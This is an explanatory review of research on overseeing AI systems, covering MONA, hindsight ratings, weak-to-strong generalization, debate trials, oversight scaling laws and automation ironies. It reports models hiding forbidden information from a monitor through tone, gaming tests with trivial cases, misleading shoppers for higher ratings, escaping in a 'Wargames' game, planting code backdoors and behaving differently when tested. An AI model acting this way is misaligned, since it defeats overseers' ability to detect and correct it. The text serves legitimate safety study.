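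The theorems are weaker evidence about real systems than the title suggests. They give equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, but designers choose goals on purpose and, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, usually try to choose good ones. The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Neither paper measures how often training produces a system that seeks power.

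### Borrowing the overseer's foresight

An operator would like an agent that takes the audit into account but has no reason to plan against him. To produce such an agent, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later, even by a route nobody understands. Under MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this score without seeing what the action leads to.

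In the example of the missing record, skipping it earns 10 immediately. An overseer who remembers the audit gives skipping an approval score of −1,000, so the agent learns to keep the record. An overseer who doesn't know about the audit gives it 0, so the agent learns to skip the record. Training therefore teaches the agent no more foresight than the overseer has. The benefit is that training does not reward the agent for a scheme whose early steps bring reward only later, because the later reward never counts towards the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues call such a scheme *multi-step reward hacking*.

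The researchers tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher measured reward than under MONA, but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The feedback at each step was the same under both methods. The programmer with the tax code would be in a similar position if he let the model write its own tests. The researchers instructed the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it was already too good for training to improve it much.

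In the second setting, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten version. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by covertly conveying nationality in the rewrite.

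Under ordinary training, the model signalled an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the model described these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor hardly ever objected. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the monitor had little influence. They once rewarded mentions of nationality by accident, and the ordinarily trained model still hid it, probably because it already tended not to mention it. The experiment is good evidence that such models can learn to hide information, but weaker evidence that monitoring makes them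 do so.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a block entering the hole. The agent earned 1 for each block and lost 0.01 per step. It could cheat by blocking the camera's view with one block and then pushing in both, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to do this. An agent with a horizon of one step and accurate approval scores pushed in a single block as intended. When the researchers added errors to the approval scores, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons were long enough to complete it and still too short for cheating.

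MONA reduces performance, because an agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. An agent trained with MONA could still surpass people, since judging a plan is often easier than devising it. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and suggested better monitoring first.

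MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that merely recognises the test cases. It rewards this like any other success. The operator has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge, and for a very capable system those steps might have to be very small. MONA only stops this stage of training from encouraging long schemes, and doesn't remove goals the system acquired in other ways.

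### Judging before or after the consequences

MONA relies heavily on overseers to judge an action before they know its results, and people are not very good at this. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in chatbots that advise shoppers. Developers often train a chatbot on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution may give a high rating after hearing that two models have it, and find out only after buying one that neither does. Training on that rating rewards the false answer.

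Liang and colleagues compared immediate ratings with ratings given after the evaluator has seen a simulation of what happens next. For training, a large language model played both the shopper and the evaluator. The researchers scored each result by its *true utility*, which was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet her requirement. If it did, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by what she paid, so paying £1,000 when a suitable television cost £800 scored 0.8. In their main experiment, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility to below zero, while training on ratings given after the simulation raised both.

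Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in the two ways, in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return their purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
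| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

Users could hardly have told the two chatbots apart at the end of the conversation, and an operator who relied on their ratings would have chosen the worse one. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI system can run the simulation itself, even inaccurately, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. Raising false hopes then earns the chatbot no extra reward. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice, and it is much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than how a new tax rule will work. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

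The two papers give opposite advice, because MONA depends on the overseer not seeing outcomes. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes by using the score a fixed model got when it finished the task. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality to the fixed model through the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to have overseers judge before outcomes are known, and to deal with pleasing falsehoods by other means, such as scalable oversight.

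The results are compatible because the outcome scores differed in quality. The shopping experiment scored whether the customer got what she needed, which is what the operator wanted to know. The loan experiment's score rewarded the use of nationality, which the operator had forbidden, so showing the overseer more of the outcome only gave a bad proxy more influence. Hindsight helps when the later measure is sound and the system cannot tamper with it. An audit would be such a measure for the company's tax software, but its results may come years after the programmer has to decide. Customer complaints arrive sooner, but judging by them would favour code that charges too little tax, since customers who underpay have little reason to complain.

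## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system they judge

To measure how reliable an overseer is, researchers choose tasks whose answers they know and withhold those answers from the overseer. They then count how often the overseer correctly judges a more capable system's work.

Experimenters also have to create the capability gap between the overseer and the system. Some hide information from the overseer, such as the story that a set of questions is about. Others have a small language model oversee a larger one, or ask people without specialist training to judge answers to specialist questions. In a design called *sandwiching*, the system's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The weaker group uses the system to try to match the stronger group, whose answers serve as the standard. Many experiments replace the stronger group with a fixed list of correct answers.

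### Strong models trained by weak ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to test whether a model trained on a weaker overseer's judgements must be as unreliable as that overseer.

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it answer new questions. Some of its answers are wrong.
2. Train a large model on the small model's answers.
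3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the small model's answers, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. If they score 60%, 75% and 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that scored 60%, the same as its supervisor, would have recovered none of it.

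A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from its earlier training on text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some information about whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor only has to bring that information out, and can do so with imperfect answers.

Nearly all the students did beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

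| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tests | More than 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The last task is the closest to what operators need, because it is the job of a reward model. The effect of the capability gap also differed between tasks. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language tests but less on chess.

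Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tests by also rewarding the student for being confident in its answers, even where the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method worked slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and did not help on every test. Because it gives the student's answers more weight against the supervisor's, it helps when the student knows better but can reinforce the student's mistakes when the supervisor is right.

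Too much training on a weak supervisor's answers does harm, because a student that copied them perfectly would recover nothing. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language tests, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, just as finding the peak of the true score did in the reward model experiments.

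Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warned that this may not continue when the supervisors are people, because future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including the wrong ones. The students in these experiments had no special reason to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes. They had also read text by people who could do most of these tasks. No such text exists for abilities that no person has, so a supervisor may find those abilities harder to bring out.

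Later theory partly explains the limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors when it sorts examples into categories, and supports them with experiments. The main limits come from the supervisor and from what the training rewards. The supervisor must do well on new examples and be well calibrated, so that when it is 80% sure, for example, it is right 80% of the time. The student must not train for too long on the supervisor's answers.

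When the task is to predict a quantity, the same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and their disagreement, on the same scale, is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. An operator could measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but that measurement would not confirm the assumptions.

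### Overseers that make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of training with 12 pairs of models on 15 sets of questions. Disagreement between the two models mattered here too. Students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors, presumably because a weak supervisor can still have learned things that a strong student hasn't. If so, a student that made good use of that knowledge could exceed the ceiling that Burns and colleagues measured.

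Similarity is a problem for checking work as well. Suppose a system and its overseer each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the overseer flags every answer he disagrees with. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. An older measure called *error consistency* shows how far the real figure exceeds this:

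error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the overseer and the system agree on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent. The overseer is as accurate as before but catches only 45% of the system's mistakes instead of 90%.

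A less accurate overseer can catch more of the system's mistakes than one who thinks like the system, if his own mistakes are different. Someone who is right 80% of the time, independently of the system, catches 80% of its mistakes. He also objects to 20% of its correct answers, compared with 5% for the overseer who thinks like the system. This is a reason to keep people in the process even after models answer more questions correctly than people do, provided somebody can sort out the disagreements.

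Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' probabilities into account. Two models that favour opposite answers by 51% to 49% are nearly identical, but a measure based only on their final answers would count them as opposites.

They then had nine models judge whether many other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions were right, without showing the judges the correct answers. In a separate multiple-choice test on the same questions, scored against an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Yet a larger Qwen model, acting as judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

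This favouritism extended beyond models from the same family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate each model was. The link was weaker, but still present, for larger judges. Goel and colleagues also found that the errors of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a company that buys a second model to check the first one's tax code will get less protection than the second model's accuracy suggests.

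### Trials of debate

Trials can test whether real judges pick the right side in a debate, which the proofs do not show. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and a debate transcript of at most 900 words, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

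For comparison, the researchers tested *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge questions it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The judges were language models and 21 people selected for the quality of their judgements.

| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

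Model judges that could read the story scored about 93%, so debate closed well over half of the gap for model judges without it. Debate seemed to close nearly all of the gap for people, since readers in an earlier study had scored 89% with the story. However, Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on their questions, which they had picked because they were unambiguous.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Training on reviewers' approval had a similar harmful effect in the experiments on misleading answers, where the reviewers had no opposing argument to read. The same optimisation pressure may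 therefore help judges rather than mislead them when the model faces an opponent, at least where the true side has better evidence to quote.

Human judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their own verdicts. In one version of the debates, they were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. An operator could accept the confident verdicts and have someone check the rest in another way. Letting judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. They made most of their mistakes because the honest debater had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

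The marked quotations were essential because without them, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story and the judge could not have detected it. The judge's only handicap was that he had not read the text. The programmer's difficulty is different, because he can read all of the tax code.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges that lacked ability as well as information. The debaters were instances of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability. The experiments used nine sets of questions, including sets on mathematics, logic, science and images. Debate beat consultancy on every set. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other sets, it gave weaker judges little or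 no advantage.

This comparison matters more for the programmer, whose handicap is a lack of skill. Kenton and colleagues remained hopeful, partly because training has taught models to answer questions directly but given them little practice judging debates. They also did not train the debaters, who might argue better with training.

Consultancy is a weak baseline when half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer, since a judge who always believed them would score 50%. Real systems usually argue for the answer they consider best, so Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its side. Judges were as easily convinced when it chose wrongly as when it chose rightly. When one side in a debate chose its answer, judges did slightly worse than in consultancy if the choice was right and much better if it was wrong.

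*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. It adds that in an earlier trial with human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

A recent experiment with people casts some doubt on the assumption that truth is easier to defend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure, both kinds of claim were equally persuasive. False claims were less persuasive only when the person was already confident of the truth. This was uncommon, since people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

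In one of the experiments, arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. The paper suggests that this advantage might shrink further as models become more persuasive, although the models may also have argued best for whatever they were already biased towards. Khan and colleagues saw the opposite trend, but their judges heard both sides and could rely on verified quotations. Both results could be right if persuasive skill helps the truth only when judges also hear an opponent and have reliable evidence.

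### Judges who know that the system is usually right

Unlike the judge in most debate trials, the programmer has a reason to favour one side beforehand, because the model that wrote his tax code has usually been right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges in this position in *Confirmation bias*, named for the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

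In their first study, 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 known to get 75% of them right. The researchers told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely, while the other half only talked to it.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. An overall gain was hard to get because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. If the arguments had raised accuracy by 9 percentage points on the questions the model got wrong, a loss of 3 points on the others would have cancelled the benefit. An operator might still want people to read both arguments if a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

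In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also got advice from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong. The advice gave no overall advantage. So letting the programmer spend another afternoon on research may raise his confidence in the code without improving his decision.

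Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people using a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On questions about factual knowledge, people did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Much of their success may therefore have come from simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

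Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, which gives him an expected score of 60%. Suppose also that a model gets 75% right, both on the questions he knows and on the others. If he uses his own answer when he knows it and the model's otherwise, the team scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. That beats both of them, even though he hasn't judged any arguments. If the model gets 98% right, the team scores 98.4%, so he adds only 0.4 percentage points. A team can therefore beat its members today even if the person would be of little use in overseeing a more capable model. To show that an oversight method works, an experiment has to compare it with simply accepting the system's answers.

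### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Most of these experiments test a few combinations of judge and system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how success depends on the size of the gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer, which they called the Guard, and an adversary called the Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each model played both roles and received a separate rating for each. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

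p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H the adversary's. Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9% of the time.

General ability is not the same as skill at a particular game. As a rough measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected the two to be related in three stages. Below some level of general ability *g*₁, a model is too weak to play, so its game rating stays at a minimum. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, the rating rises in a straight line:

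game rating = minimum + α(*g* − *g*₁)

Above *g*₂, further ability brings no benefit. The slope α measures how much general ability helps in the game. If α is 0.5, a model with 200 more points of general ability gains 100 points in the game, which raises its chance against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

The researchers checked this pattern with a counting game. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 will always win, because the opponent can't stop them from reaching the next number in the sequence. A model that has found this strategy cannot play any better. The models' ratings roughly followed the three stages, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

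Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely.

- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify the one secret enemy among them through discussion and votes. The villagers are the overseers.
- In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a third decides. The judge is the overseer.
- In *Backdoor Code*, one model adds a hidden flaw to a short program and another has to say whether the program contains one.
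- In *Wargames*, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the system that monitors it. A third model narrates events and decides the outcome.

| Game | Effect of general ability on the overseer | Effect on the adversary | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Strong improvement | Weaker improvement | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improvement | Almost none | 51.7% |
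| Backdoor Code | Slight improvement | Strong improvement | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improvement | Almost none | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate was barely better than guessing. Its figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues still found debate's slopes promising, because a more capable judge did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The same held for two of the three other sets of questions they tried. On the third, the capability of the judge and the debaters made little difference.

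Backdoor Code, the game closest to the programmer's job, has the most worrying slopes, but the details are less alarming. More capable adversaries won more often because they produced a working flaw more often. Their working flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models. The programs were also short and the flaws often obvious to people, so a large tax system could be easier or harder to attack.

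The success rates are estimates from straight lines fitted to the results, and each assumes the best number of oversight steps. The models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for ChatGPT-4o, so none was 400 points ahead of another. The estimates would be wrong if the trends bent outside the tested range, as the counting game suggests they sometimes do.

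### Chains of overseers

A large capability gap might be easier to manage in small steps. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues calculated how many steps are best, assuming every step has to succeed.

The result depends on two gaps. The *general gap* is how far the final system exceeds the first overseer in general ability. The *domain gap* is how far the final system's rating as an adversary exceeds the first overseer's rating as an overseer. If both slopes are 1, the chance that a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds is

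p(*n*) = [1 + 10^((domain gap − general gap + general gap/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*)

With a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0, the first overseer and the final system are evenly matched in a single step, so the overseer has a 50% chance of success. More steps change the odds.

| Steps | Overseer's lead in each game | Chance of success per step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
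| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 350 points | 88% | 37% |

Splitting the gap helps at first because this game favours the overseer. Against an adversary of the same general ability, the overseer would have a 400-point lead and a 91% chance of winning. It loses that whole lead if it faces the final system directly, but only half of it at each step if the gap is split in two.

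Adding steps eventually stops helping because the chance of success at each step can't exceed 91%, however small the step is. Going from one step to two raises that chance from 50% to 76%, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. Going from four to eight raises it by only three or four percentage points, which is too little to make up for doubling the number of steps that must succeed.

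If the game is even between equals, chaining does not help. With both gaps at 400, one step succeeds about 9% of the time and two steps about 6%. The best number of steps also depends on the slopes. It rose with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames because ability helped the overseer more than the adversary. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

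Burns and colleagues had tried a chain of real models in their training experiments. They put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, and trained each model on the answers of the next smaller one. Compared with training the largest model directly on the smallest one's answers, this clearly helped on chess puzzles, where a wider gap had made recovery worse. It helped only a little on the language tests and not at all in predicting people's preferences. In both the experiment and the theory, chains can help, depending on the task.

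The calculation generously assumes that an adversary that loses one game can be trusted as the overseer in the next. Catching the model that plays the villain in a game of Mafia does not make that model reliable. Someone would still have to find out what was wrong with it and correct it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may also depend on one another, which could make the chain more or less likely to fail than the formula predicts.

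### Repeated rounds

Even a successful chain may have to work again for the next system. If a failure in any round would mean losing control for good, and each round has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of still being in control after *t*/τ rounds is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ), where *t* is the time elapsed and τ the time between rounds. Engels and colleagues define the *control half-life* as the time after which this chance has fallen to one half:

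half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*)

If each round has a 1% chance of failure, the half-life is about 69 rounds, the same as for an agent that gets 99% of its steps right and cannot recover from a mistake. That is almost six years with monthly rounds, but about ten weeks with daily ones. An operator can gain time by making each round safer or by running rounds less often. The formula assumes that the chance of failure stays constant, but the estimates for the four games get worse as the systems become stronger.

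Engels and colleagues call *p* the Compton constant when it refers to losing control of a superintelligent system, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have put the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000. Engels and colleagues would like AI developers to make similar estimates, as other industries do. American rules allow about one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and serious damage to a reactor core about once in 10,000 years. The formula is useful for setting out the problem, but nobody has a reliable value of *p*. Engels and colleagues hope to get one eventually from more realistic games.

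### Gaps and motives outside the tests

The capability gaps in all of these experiments are much smaller than the one that worries researchers most. Burns and colleagues came closest in one respect, because training their largest models took about ten million times as much computing power as training their smallest, but people could still do most of the tasks. An overseer facing a system with knowledge no person has might do worse than any of these trends predict, or better if the system can give good explanations.

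The systems also had no aims of their own that conflicted with the overseer's. Engels and colleagues told models to act against the overseer, and the debaters in the earlier trials argued for the side they were given. Khan and colleagues noted that their models had received training that encourages honesty, and that debate might not work with models that try to deceive. Engels and colleagues thought it would be more realistic to train models to act against their overseers over time, but they could not do this with models whose owners do not allow such training.

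A model that defeats its overseer when told to may never try it unprompted. But it is becoming harder to observe what a model does without such instructions, because some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 in 2026 and did not consider the results reliable evidence of the model's intentions, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

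Most of the tests were short. The judges chose between two answers, read a few hundred words or inspected one small program. To review a month of an agent's work, they would also have to decide what to look at, and errors could build up between inspections. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models are better at both attacking and checking, so the old success rates are out of date, and only repeating the experiments would show which ability has improved more.

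As of 2026, AI safety researchers still don't know whether debate, or giving overseers more computing power, will work for superhuman systems. They want better debate methods, oversight that works despite systematic human errors, and combinations of people and trusted weaker models, and they want to measure how reliable each arrangement is. They also warn that better oversight won't necessarily improve safety, since developers could use it to train systems that nobody can properly monitor.

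Developers already use AI models internally to oversee other models, including in safety tests, and the people in charge may struggle to understand how that oversight works. Nobody has yet verified that the overseeing models are trustworthy.

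## People in charge of machines that outperform them

People in chemical plants, cockpits and trading firms have long supervised machines that do part of the job better than they could. Their experience shows how well oversight works under boredom and time pressure, conditions that laboratory tests of weak judges mostly leave out. Supervision can fail because the overseer misses a warning through inattention, doesn't understand it, understands it too late, or has no authority to act on it. These failures often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

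### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate industrial plants because they consider the workers unreliable, then leave those workers whatever tasks the designers could not think how to automate. The workers usually have to watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

Research on vigilance has shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Some managers made workers write down the readings to keep them alert, though Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

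Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs automatic controls because they do the job better than the worker, then asks the worker to check that they are doing it properly. The computer decides faster than he can and takes more factors into account, so he cannot check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and he has little basis for that if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. She called this "an impossible task". That goes a little too far, because someone who could not run a boiler by hand can still see that its pressure is too high. But it describes the programmer with the tax code well, since he has no equally simple sign that something is wrong.

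The worker also becomes worse at taking over. An experienced worker moves a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time spent only monitoring, the experienced worker may perform like the inexperienced one. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing, which workers who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get. And when he has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

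Bainbridge's remedies have drawbacks. Workers could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of. If people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. When failures develop within seconds, people can't respond in time, even with practice and understanding, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

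She argued from other people's research and did not measure how often these problems cause accidents. Worse oversight also does not always mean worse results. Suppose an old system makes 100 mistakes a month and an alert worker catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A new system makes only 5, and a bored worker catches 1, so 4 get through. The plant is safer even though the worker catches a smaller share of the mistakes. But it would be less safe if each of those 4 mistakes did more than five times as much damage as each of the 20, which could happen if the new system builds many further actions on a mistake.

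### What people add to a better machine

Many experiments have since measured how well people perform with an AI system's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

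Overall, teams of people and AI systems did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI system alone (*g* = −0.23). Teams outperformed both when people were better than the AI system (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when it was better than people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of one group of researchers who found both patterns with the same experimental design.

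| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 review, the person saw the AI system's advice and made the final decision. When the task is to judge whether a hotel review is fake or genuine, overruling the advice either corrects a mistake or makes one, so the person has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. If the person's mistakes and the system's were independent, the system would be right in about 69% of their disagreements, so the person would help only if they could tell when to overrule it. The people in the experiment could not, and they introduced four more mistakes than they corrected for every 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also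 better at knowing when to trust the advice. Explanations from the AI system, or statements of how confident it was, made no significant difference.

These results suggest that a company that cares only about average accuracy should remove the person whenever the machine is better. But the experiments count every error equally. A pilot who makes his aircraft's course slightly less accurate may still be worth having if he prevents one crash, and short experiments don't include crashes. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because the better of two measured scores tends to be overrated (the optimiser's curse). This matters most when the person and the machine are about equally good, and it could hardly explain a gap as large as 0.54.

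The experiments in the 2024 review mostly used older kinds of AI. Recchia and colleagues noted that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, teams were on average neither better nor worse than the stronger partner. A larger review of experiments with generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures, suggests that this was not a sign of teams improving. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, dated 26 October, covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and did worse than the stronger partner (*g* = −0.35).

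Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new review came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone. Most of this research therefore shows that AI helps people, without testing whether adding a person improves on the AI system's own work. Teams did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. In the earlier review, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. The company with the tax software could try dividing the work by having the model write the calculations while the programmer, who knows the company's customers, lists the unusual cases that the software must handle.

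The new review is an example of people overseeing AI. AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, in what they describe as a sanity check. They also had a model from another family check a random sample, but warn that models from different families may make similar errors. The earlier review found the same pattern without this automated pipeline, which is probably the better reason to believe the result.

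### Loss of skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions, or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors in around 55% of such cases, even though they had the information to catch the problem. The pilots knew how to fly and check their instruments but failed through lack of attention, so more flight training would not have been the obvious remedy.

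The article is mainly about a different danger, that better AI can weaken oversight. It argues that overseers stay competent through practice, and that a better system leaves them less of it. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to offices. The article gives the example of a lawyer who has reviewed AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any, and asks when he would stop noticing an important omission. It offers no measurements of such a loss of skill.

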